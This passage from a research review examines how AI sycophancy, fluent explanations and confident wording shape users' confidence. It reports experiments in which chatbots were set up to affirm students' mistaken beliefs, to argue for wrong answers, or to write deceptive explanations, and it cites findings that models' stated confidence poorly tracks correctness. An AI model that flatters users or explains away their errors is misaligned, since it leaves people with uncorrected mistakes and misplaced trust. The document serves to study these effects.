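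The table shows how often each combination would occur in 100 two-choice questions for the invented user from the earlier second-opinion example. The user is 60% sure of each answer and right 60% of the time. The AI is right 80% of the time when it doesn't echo the user.

| How often the AI echoes | User right, AI agrees | User wrong, AI agrees | User right, AI disagrees | User wrong, AI disagrees | Warranted confidence after agreement |
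|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 86% |
| Half the time | 54 | 24 | 6 | 16 | 69% |
| Always | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

As before, a well-calibrated user's confidence should rise to 86% when the AI that never echoes agrees and fall to 27% when it disagrees. These changes should be the same whether the user is right or wrong, because the user sees only the AI's conclusion. Even a perfectly calibrated user therefore becomes more confident in the eight wrong answers that this AI confirms. That increase is reasonable, since 48 of the 56 confirmed answers are right.

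A rise in confidence in a confirmed mistake doesn't prove that someone trusts the AI too much. Researchers also need to know what share of all the confirmed answers were right. With the AI that always agrees, that share is 60%, so a user whose confidence rises to 86% is overconfident by 26 points.

### Students debugging code with an agreeable chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two small programs, one that predicted who had a high income and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, such as failing to put measurements with very different ranges on a common scale. Students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

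The researchers planted errors in the code but left students to form their own misconceptions about it. Before each chat, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They also rated 12 statements about it, such as "The training dataset has outliers", from −100 (confident it is false) to 100 (confident it is true), and rated them again after the chat. The researchers reversed the sign where necessary so that a positive score always meant a correct belief. For example, a student who rated a false statement 80 would score −80.

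Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. A separate copy of the model, which had the solutions, gave the chatbot a list of the student's likely misconceptions after each message. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct them. The other chatbot got the same list without those instructions, which was enough for it to correct most mistakes.

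Students' average scores rose significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the sycophantic one. The difference came mainly from beliefs that were wrong at the start, which improved with the less sycophantic chatbot and stayed about the same with the other. Beliefs that were already correct did not change significantly with either.

Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their results show more clearly that it leaves them uncorrected. Wrong beliefs did not become significantly stronger after the sycophantic chats. Students also rated the two chatbots similarly on whether each had made them more confident in their ideas. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, the clearest difference also came from the critical chatbot.

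The AI's agreement could still have reinforced the wrong answers slightly. When researchers select ratings because they were wrong, those ratings tend to move towards neutral when people answer again, so an unchanged score may mean that the AI's agreement offset this drift.

The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots. This is compatible with the change in scores, because a student who goes from 70 points sure of a false statement to 10 is much better calibrated but still wrong. The less sycophantic chatbot seems to have changed how sure students were more than which side they took.

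The size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate is a difference of about 22 points on the scale from −100 to 100, but the statistical model also adjusts this difference by about 17 points for frequent chatbot users. If the main estimate describes the less frequent users, as is usual in such models, the difference for frequent users is only about 4 points. Since 15 of the 24 students used chatbots daily, the 22-point estimate may depend on fewer than ten people.

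The difference in performance was clearer. Bo and colleagues scored each repaired program from 0% (no improvement on the faulty original) to 100% (every planted error fixed). Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not significantly above 0%.

Most students did not notice the sycophancy. Half saw no difference between the chatbots, five noticed only unrelated differences such as formatting, and only seven described a difference related to agreement. Some students blamed themselves, including one who thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. The students did have some sense of how well they had done, because they rated their programs as more improved after using the less sycophantic chatbot.

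A correction helps only if the user accepts it. One student insisted that a program used only six features and so was not overfitting. Overfitting means fitting the training data so closely that the program does badly on new data. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that the program was overfitting. In what is called a true conflict error, the student ignored this advice and later rated the chatbot's reliability low because of it.

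Sycophancy probably has a smaller effect in everyday use than it did in the experiment. The less sycophantic chatbot had a list of the student's mistakes, drawn up by a model that had the solutions, which ordinary assistants don't have. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with. Because every student had a chatbot, the experiment didn't test whether the sycophantic one was worse than no help.

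### Experts whose mistakes match the AI's

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first judged the images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5.

The AI was a real image-recognition model that had no access to the experts' estimates, so any agreement came from two independent estimates being close, not from sycophancy. It detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made many errors in some of the others.

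Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than five percentage points from the true figure. In some cases, the expert was wrong both alone and with the AI. Experts' confidence averaged 3.87 in the 78 of these cases where the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. It averaged 3.24 in another 139 where the AI's estimate was further from the expert's first one.

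This suggests that experts feel surer of a mistake when an AI shares it, but the evidence is weak. The researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant, and the two sets of cases involved different mixes of images. An expert and an AI are more likely to give similar estimates for a clear image, which the expert may have felt surer of before seeing the AI's estimate. Comparing each rating with the same expert's confidence two weeks earlier would help rule this out.

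The gap may also come more from disagreement lowering confidence than from agreement raising it. Average confidence across all estimates made with the AI was 3.64, closer to the figure for confirmed mistakes than for disputed ones. This comparison is rough because the overall average includes correct estimates.

The experts' higher confidence may even have been justified. If the AI was accurate often enough, estimates that it confirmed would have been right more often than those it disputed. The comparison includes only mistakes, so it can't show whether the confidence was justified. Determining that would require data on the confidence and accuracy of every estimate that the AI came close to, right or wrong.

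Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The experts relied more on the AI when they were rushed, but their confidence hardly changed (3.63 with the countdown and 3.65 without it).

Agreement can also raise people's trust in the AI. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), mental-health professionals and psychology students saw patient assessments from a mock AI system. They were more inclined to trust and accept its recommendations when these matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. The study measured trust in the AI and acceptance of its advice, so it doesn't show that participants became more confident in their own diagnoses. But someone who trusts an AI more because it agreed with their mistake may give too much weight to its agreement next time.

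People may also adopt an AI's level of confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants made a decision, saw an AI's prediction and confidence level, and then made a final decision. The average gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 points to 3.0. Their confidence matched the AI's more closely when their final decision agreed with its prediction.

Users are wrong to copy an AI's confidence when it agrees with them. If a user is 90% sure of an answer to a two-choice question, and an independent, well-calibrated AI is 70% sure of the same answer, the user should become about 95% sure. Moving towards 70% would make them less confident, even though the AI's agreement is evidence for their answer.

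### Confidence after the AI disagrees

The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* come close to measuring confidence in all four combinations of a right or wrong answer with AI agreement or disagreement. In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. The first four discussions covered two questions the student had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. For one group, GPT-4.5 always argued for the wrong answer, so it supported the student's two mistakes and argued against their two correct answers. For another group, it always argued for the right answer.

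Students rated their confidence before and after every discussion, but the analysis of how much the AI influenced them covers only discussions in which it disagreed. The researchers released their data, so others could calculate how much confidence rose when the AI confirmed a mistake.

The published results show that disagreement can also produce unwarranted confidence. In the fifth discussion, GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's answer, and it persuaded the student 79% of the time. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, though some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked questions that the students were especially unsure about. Accuracy did not improve (it was 51% before and 47% after), and GPT-4.5 was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one.

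A persuasive critic can therefore make people as confident in a wrong answer as a flatterer can. But these students at least learned that there was a case for another answer, which a student may never learn if the AI confirms their mistake.

### Why confirmed mistakes go unchecked

When an AI disagrees with a user, the user has a reason to look again, because at least one of them must be wrong, but agreement gives no such reason. *AI and XAI second opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee, 2025) describes a debate among medical ethicists about whether medical practice should treat the two cases differently. Kempt and Nagel would let an AI provide the second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's view. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees.

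Suppose that the invented user with 100 questions asks a colleague only when the AI disagrees, and that the colleague always finds the right answer. If the AI never echoes the user, the user consults the colleague 44 times, and eight mistakes remain. If the AI echoes the user half the time, the user consults the colleague 22 times, and 24 mistakes remain. If the AI always agrees, the user never consults the colleague, and all 40 mistakes remain.

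The user would struggle to discover this from experience, because how often an AI echoes them doesn't affect how often it is right when it disagrees. The AI that never echoes and the one that echoes half the time are both right in 73% of the disagreements that the colleague settles, so they seem equally reliable, even though the second has confirmed three times as many mistakes. The user also misjudges their own ability, because they never learn about the mistakes the AI confirmed.

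In the bachelor's thesis *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, Victor Rosenbacke (2026) analysed 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. They rarely changed a diagnosis when the AI agreed with it, whether or not the diagnosis was correct, but often did when the AI disagreed. When it disagreed, their accuracy rose considerably if the AI was right and fell considerably if it was wrong. Even the best-performing quarter of dermatologists did not reliably catch mistakes that the AI had confirmed.

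Rosbach and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study of medical professionals who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of the physicians revised a wrong decision after the AI confirmed it, and these confirmed errors made up two-thirds of all errors in the study.

However, a low rate of revision doesn't prove that agreement stopped doctors from checking. A doctor might look again carefully and still find the diagnosis convincing, and an AI that agrees doesn't suggest an alternative. Doctors may also rarely change a diagnosis on a second look when there is no AI. A better test would record how doctors check, such as how long they study an image or whether they order another test, both with and without an AI. It would also record their confidence, because it is still an inference that agreement makes doctors surer and that they therefore check less.

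The debugging experiment offers some more direct evidence about searching. Students said the less sycophantic chatbot did more to help them consider alternative ideas, and they felt more mentally engaged when using it. One student who had followed the sycophantic chatbot's bad advice said, "I didn't ask for alternative ideas so it didn't give me any".

Users don't always stop working on a problem once a chatbot agrees with them, though. Another student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem the program did not have, and it supplied code to fix that problem. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more messages trying to get the irrelevant code to run instead of finding out what was wrong.

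A sycophantic chatbot like this can also confirm any mistake the user mentions, whereas the AI in the pathology study confirmed an expert's mistake only when it happened to make a similar one.

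## How fluent and confident explanations raise belief in wrong answers

When a chatbot confirms a wrong answer, it usually also gives a clear, orderly explanation for it. This can make people more confident in the answer than a bare "yes" would. Such explanations can also convince people of the chatbot's own mistakes.

### Why easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in a text. An explanation is easy to read when it uses familiar words and puts its points in a sensible order. Readers rarely think about where this ease comes from, and they tend to take it as a sign that the content is true or that they understand the subject. But the ease comes from the writing, and a wrong explanation can be as well written as a right one.

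Treating a clear explanation as a sign of a right answer probably works fairly well with people, who often hesitate or ramble when they don't know the answer. Suppose a colleague explains her answer clearly 80% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong. A clear explanation has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it should raise a listener's confidence from 60% to 75%. If a chatbot explains every answer clearly, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the listener's confidence should stay at 60% unless the content of the explanation gives them a reason to change it.

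*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people without the time or knowledge to check an explanation rely on surface features such as fluency, and that language models' explanations are nearly always fluent. It cites earlier psychological research in which people found even explanations with little content compelling.

Most experiments with language models have not isolated the effect of fluency. They compare answers with and without an explanation, or long explanations with short ones, so people may be responding to the facts in an explanation or to its length. A direct test would present the same reasoning in both clear and clumsy wording.

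### The model's confidence and the user's

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and researchers can read these probabilities. If a model chooses option C and assigned it a probability of 46%, its internal confidence in C is 46%. The user sees only the text, which may sound as assured as it would at 95%.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The 122 participants each read explanations for 40 answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

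In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of ratings with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Calibration error of the model | Calibration error of people | Discrimination by the model | Discrimination by people |
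|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10 points | 26 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 15 points | 29 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 14 points | 17 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the explanations, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. Participants who thought they knew a subject did no better than the rest.

The calibration gap is weaker evidence, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o got 85% of a broader sample of trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones people saw. Someone who correctly believed that the model was usually right would look overconfident in this experiment. That doesn't explain people's poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, since a high opinion of the model raises confidence in both.

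People who doubted an answer didn't necessarily have a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the explanation, and 82% of the time they chose the same option as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right in 39% of those cases.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why an explanation can convey more confidence than the model has in its answer. People prefer long, detailed explanations, so preference training may teach models to write more convincingly than their knowledge justifies. Alternatively, the cause may be that once a model has stated an answer, it continues with words that fit that answer, which tends to produce an argument for the answer even if the model gave it a low probability.

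### Longer explanations and surer wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were least confident in answers with no explanation and most confident in answers with long ones.

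The model chose its answer before it wrote any of these versions, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate. Long explanations also did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Wording about the model's certainty strongly affected people's confidence, which was highest when the explanation began "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure" and lowest with "I am not sure". When the researchers counted only the ratings for which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration error fell for all three models and people's discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. They chose the cut-offs for a match using the same data, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. People's own answers did not become more accurate.

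### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong answers. They asked 308 American adults eight two-choice factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, and some replies included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

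| Theta's reply | Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | Participants' accuracy when Theta was wrong | Confidence (1 to 7) when Theta was right | Confidence (1 to 7) when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

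Adding an explanation made people more confident whether Theta was right or wrong. When Theta was right, their confidence rose by about 0.7 points and their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When Theta was wrong, their confidence still rose by about half a point, even though their accuracy fell by almost 5 percentage points.

The experiment makes explanations look more harmful than they would be with a more accurate AI. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people reacted to its replies in the same way, explanations would raise overall accuracy from about 63% to 72%, so much of the extra confidence would be warranted on average. But the few wrong answers would still come with convincing explanations, so users would have little reason to check those answers in particular.

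Kim and colleagues also chose unusually hard questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. This probably explains why participants were more confident in Theta's wrong answers than in its right ones even when Theta gave no explanation.

### Deceptive explanations

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how much more persuasive an AI's false verdict is when it comes with an explanation. Each of 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half the participants saw only the verdict, and the others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. About half the verdicts were wrong.

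The researchers got deceptive explanations for false headlines by having GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is TRUE because...". A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a false verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the explanation increased it considerably.

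Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The deceptive explanations weren't necessarily better arguments, because if people's first ratings were mostly on the right side of the scale, honest explanations had less room to move them. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after such an explanation. But when an explanation's stated facts would not have established its verdict even if true, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than with a logically valid explanation.

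These results come from the headlines, and the trivia statements may be less reliable. In one example, the paper labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

### Experiments with newer models

Later experiments had more mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were right. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long "reasoning trace" before it answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

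| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Explanation for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The percentages for wrong answers are calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rates that Palod and colleagues report. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this, because both raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2 to 5. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. In the group that saw no explanation, 47% of the accepted answers were wrong, the highest share of any group.

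*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy when 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. They made the predictions with explanations second, so practice may account for some of the extra confidence.

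*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no substantial difference among its four explanation conditions in how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. A persuasive style may therefore matter less than whether there is an explanation at all.

### When the explanation supports the user's own answer

Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues rated their confidence in the AI's answer, while those who worked with Theta rated their confidence in their own. These ratings can differ widely, because a user may think the AI is probably wrong and be quite sure of a different answer. But when the AI explains why the user's existing answer is right, both ratings are about the same answer. If the explanation makes the AI's answer seem more likely to be true, it does the same for the user's.

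Users can easily get such explanations. To produce Theta's replies, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. ChatGPT gave an explanation for both. A user who believes skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, and asks a chatbot why, is making the same request. As with examples chosen to fit a user's idea, the reply may be no evidence that the user is right. More recent models may correct the mistake more often than the 2024 version of ChatGPT did.

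A smaller study by Kim and colleagues shows how confidence in an answer can grow after a person has accepted it. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT's help, then went back to the same questions and asked it to explain further, give sources or reconsider. Their confidence rose on 19 of 47 questions and fell on 8, but they changed only 3 answers. Some said they had become more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

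People may also examine an explanation less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral scenario with an AI's verdict and reasoning. In most cases, the researchers had inserted an error into the reasoning. Participants said whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the AI. Those who agreed more with the verdict tended to trust the AI more (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error (−0.29).

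Park and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement reduces scrutiny, but participants answered the question about errors first, and finding an error may have given them a good reason to disagree with the verdict. Asking for participants' own moral judgment before they saw the AI's would help separate the two explanations.

The same experiment randomly varied the AI's tone. Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "without doubt", lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It had no significant effect on agreement or trust. Some of the reasoning contained no error, so confident wording may make people less inclined to object in general rather than worse at finding mistakes.

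### When users take on the AI's confidence

An AI's displayed confidence may also affect how sure people are of judgments they make without its help. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people used details such as age and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI and then 40 more alone. When working with the AI, they gave their own prediction and confidence rating before seeing the AI's, so its advice on a case could not affect their confidence rating for that case.

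The AI's average confidence of 80.4% closely matched its 80% accuracy. The participants were right only about 64% of the time. While they worked with the AI, their average confidence moved 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's. When they later worked without it, their confidence was still 0.30 standard deviations closer than at the start. The same shift occurred among people who only watched the AI make the final decisions.

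In the last stage, most of the shift remained among people who never learned whether their predictions were right, but the remaining shift was smaller and not statistically significant among those who found out after each prediction.

Accuracy did not change between stages, so any change in confidence also changed calibration. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence worsened their calibration. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence improved their calibration.

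The experiment had no group that worked without an AI, so other explanations are possible. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so gaining confidence through practice would also have brought them closer to its level. Some who started out more confident than the AI became less so, but extreme ratings often become more moderate when people repeat a task. Randomly assigning people to AIs that display different levels of confidence would be a better test.

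The AI in this experiment was a statistical model that displayed percentages. We don't know whether a chatbot's confident prose has the same lasting effect, but its confidence would often be a worse guide to whether its answer is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models' confidence was largely unrelated to whether their answers were right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested six leading models on one narrow task, found that stated confidence gave no useful sign of correctness in five of them.

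### Contradictions and sources

An explanation that contradicts itself may help people reject a wrong answer. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons.

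Contradictions help only when people notice them, and missing information is harder to notice. In the study by Park and colleagues, 69% of people reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself, but only 39% did when it left out an important step. Even when the reasoning was sound, 16% reported an error. Sycophantic chatbots tend to make this kind of omission by giving one-sided facts and leaving out other perspectives.

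Source links gave clearer results because Kim and colleagues assigned them at random. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, links reduced the share of people who accepted it from 78.2% to 68.2%, yet average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43. Some of this increase was warranted, since more people had the right answer. But about two-thirds still had the wrong one, and the published averages combine their confidence with that of people who rejected Theta's answer, so it isn't clear whether the links reduced misplaced confidence.

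Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click, but this may be because more careful people were more likely to click. The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources chatbots give. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

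## Overrating one's own performance after working with AI

An AI can make people overconfident by doing part of their work, even if it never agrees with them. Someone who pastes a logic problem into ChatGPT and submits its answer may overestimate their score because they credit themselves with the system's reasoning, or because they assume the answer was right. The second mistake is about the AI's ability, so even people who are modest about their own logic can make it.

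### Logic problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the American law-school admission test. In the first experiment, all 246 participants had a ChatGPT window next to each problem and had to send at least one message before answering. At the end, they estimated how many they had solved correctly.

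Participants got 13.0 right on average but estimated that they had got 16.5 right. Nobody got more than 16 right, so the average estimate was higher than the top score.

ChatGPT working alone averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts, slightly better than the people who used it. Most participants seem to have added little to its answers. About three-quarters of their messages copied all or part of the problem, and 59% described relying heavily on the AI. Fernandes and colleagues report that 55% of participants beat ChatGPT, but a score of 14 was enough, and 59 of those 136 people scored exactly 14.

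The second experiment added a group without AI and promised everyone extra pay for an accurate estimate.

| Group | Participants | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

### Overestimation with and without AI

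The first experiment had no comparison group, so Fernandes and colleagues used results from 3,543 people who had tried the same problems without AI for a study published in 2021. The earlier group averaged 9.5, so ChatGPT seemed to add about 3.5 points. People in that group also seemed less prone to overestimate themselves. But the two samples came from different years and answered slightly different questions, because only the later participants were asked how many problems they had solved "using the AI".

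The second experiment gives a fairer comparison, and the overestimate did not grow with AI use. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and people's estimates of their scores by 3.5. People without AI overestimated their performance just as much, although the headline of an Aalto University news release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, implies that AI causes the error.

AI may even have reduced overconfidence, judging by people's confidence ratings after each answer. With ChatGPT, confidence averaged about 85 on a scale from 0 to 100 and 67% of answers were right, a gap of 18 points. Without AI, confidence averaged about 75 and 49% of answers were right, a gap of more than 25 points. The comparison is rough because the scale ran from "unsure" to "certain", so the ratings are not exactly percentages.

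ChatGPT made no clear difference to discrimination, which was 0.62 with it and 0.61 without it, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Fernandes and colleagues do not say that they assigned participants to the two groups at random. They also excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush may know they are guessing, or may be the most careless judges of their own work, so removing them could have shifted the result in either direction.

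### Trusting the AI or crediting oneself

In the first experiment, participants also estimated how many problems ChatGPT would have got right alone, and their answers suggest that misplaced trust in ChatGPT explains much of the overestimate. Their average guess was 17.7, about 4 more than ChatGPT actually got right. The guesses varied so widely that some must have been above 20, but the average was still 17.7 or 18.0 in the two groups whose guesses varied least. Someone who overrated ChatGPT by this much and copied its answers would overestimate their own score by a similar amount.

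Participants did not think more highly of their own logical reasoning after the task. Both before and after it, they estimated that they would get 11.6 answers right without AI.

Most of the overestimate was there before participants began, when they expected to get 16.0 questions right with ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people overestimated the benefits of even a sham AI, which also suggests that expectations matter a lot.

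There are still some signs that people took credit for themselves. On average, participants thought they had done better than 69% of the others in the experiment. Everyone had the same ChatGPT, so overrating the AI can't explain that. But they had expected to beat 67% before they started, and people commonly rate themselves above average without any AI.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* provides stronger evidence that users credit themselves for successes. Students with open access to ChatGPT became more confident even when some of its advice was wrong. They also showed a stronger self-serving bias, the tendency to credit oneself for successes and blame something else for failures.

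### AI literacy

In both experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20), but did not score any better. The questionnaire also covered critical appraisal of AI and practical skill in using it. These had weaker links with overestimation, and only one of the four correlations was statistically significant.

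Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, claims more than the data support in the Aalto news release: "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Participants also rated their own AI literacy, so those who tend to think well of themselves may have rated both their literacy and their score highly. They filled in the questionnaire after the task, so believing they had done well may have led some to rate their understanding of AI more highly.

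The group without AI did not fill in the questionnaire, so it remains possible that people who claim technical knowledge overestimate themselves just as much when they work alone.

### Low scorers and high scorers

Without AI, people who do badly on a test usually overestimate their scores the most, while those who do best tend to underestimate theirs. Psychologists call this the Dunning-Kruger effect.

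In the first experiment with ChatGPT, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. This gap fits a weaker version of the pattern, but a general tendency to guess high can also produce it, because high scorers have less room to overestimate. Someone who got 16 out of 20 right can overestimate by at most 4 points, compared with 10 for someone who got 10 right.

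Fernandes and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates bias from noise. Bias pushes everyone's estimate up or down. Noise is a lack of information about one's own skill, and it draws estimates towards the middle. In the model, a person with skill θ solves a share Φ(θ) of the problems, where Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to 50%. The share they think they solved is

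Φ((θ + *b*) / σ)

where *b* is the bias and σ is the noise. If σ is 1, only bias matters. If σ is larger, dividing by it shrinks the differences in skill, so weak performers guess too high relative to strong ones.

In the model, *b* was 0.23 and σ was 1.78 for the 2021 sample without AI, while *b* was 0.45 and σ was 1.01 for the first ChatGPT group. The table shows the estimates these values imply for people with three different scores.

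| Actual score out of 20 | Implied estimate, 2021 sample without AI | Implied estimate, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, the weakest of these three people overestimates their own performance by 2.7 points, and the strongest underestimates theirs by 1.5. With ChatGPT, all three overestimate their performance, by 2 to 3.4 points.

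The second experiment replicated only part of this result. Noise was again close to 1 with ChatGPT (1.13) and higher without AI (1.53). Bias had been about twice as high with AI in the first comparison, but this time it was slightly lower with AI (0.63) than without it (0.75), and the difference was too uncertain to establish its direction.

The model also doesn't measure the unaided skill of people in the ChatGPT groups. Nobody in those groups took the test alone, so "skill" means how well a person did with ChatGPT. People who are weak at logic may still have overestimated their scores the most, but copying ChatGPT's answers would have hidden their weakness. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they had done.

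### Event plans with missing steps

A person who copies an answer to a multiple-choice problem can't add much to it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) used a more open task in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asking people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7 before and after writing each plan.

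In the first experiment, 200 people planned four events and could get advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand. They asked for advice on 81% of the events. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 146 people to get advice on two of the four events and 154 people to get none.

The researchers had secretly deleted important steps from the advice, such as arranging how everyone would get to the campsite. They then used GPT-4 to score how many of the steps in a model plan each participant had included, and whether the participant had thought of the deleted ones.

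| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice: completeness of plans | 55% | 27% |
| Free choice: plans that included the deleted step | 15% | 30% |
| Random assignment: completeness of plans | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Random assignment: share of deleted steps included | 18% | 25% |

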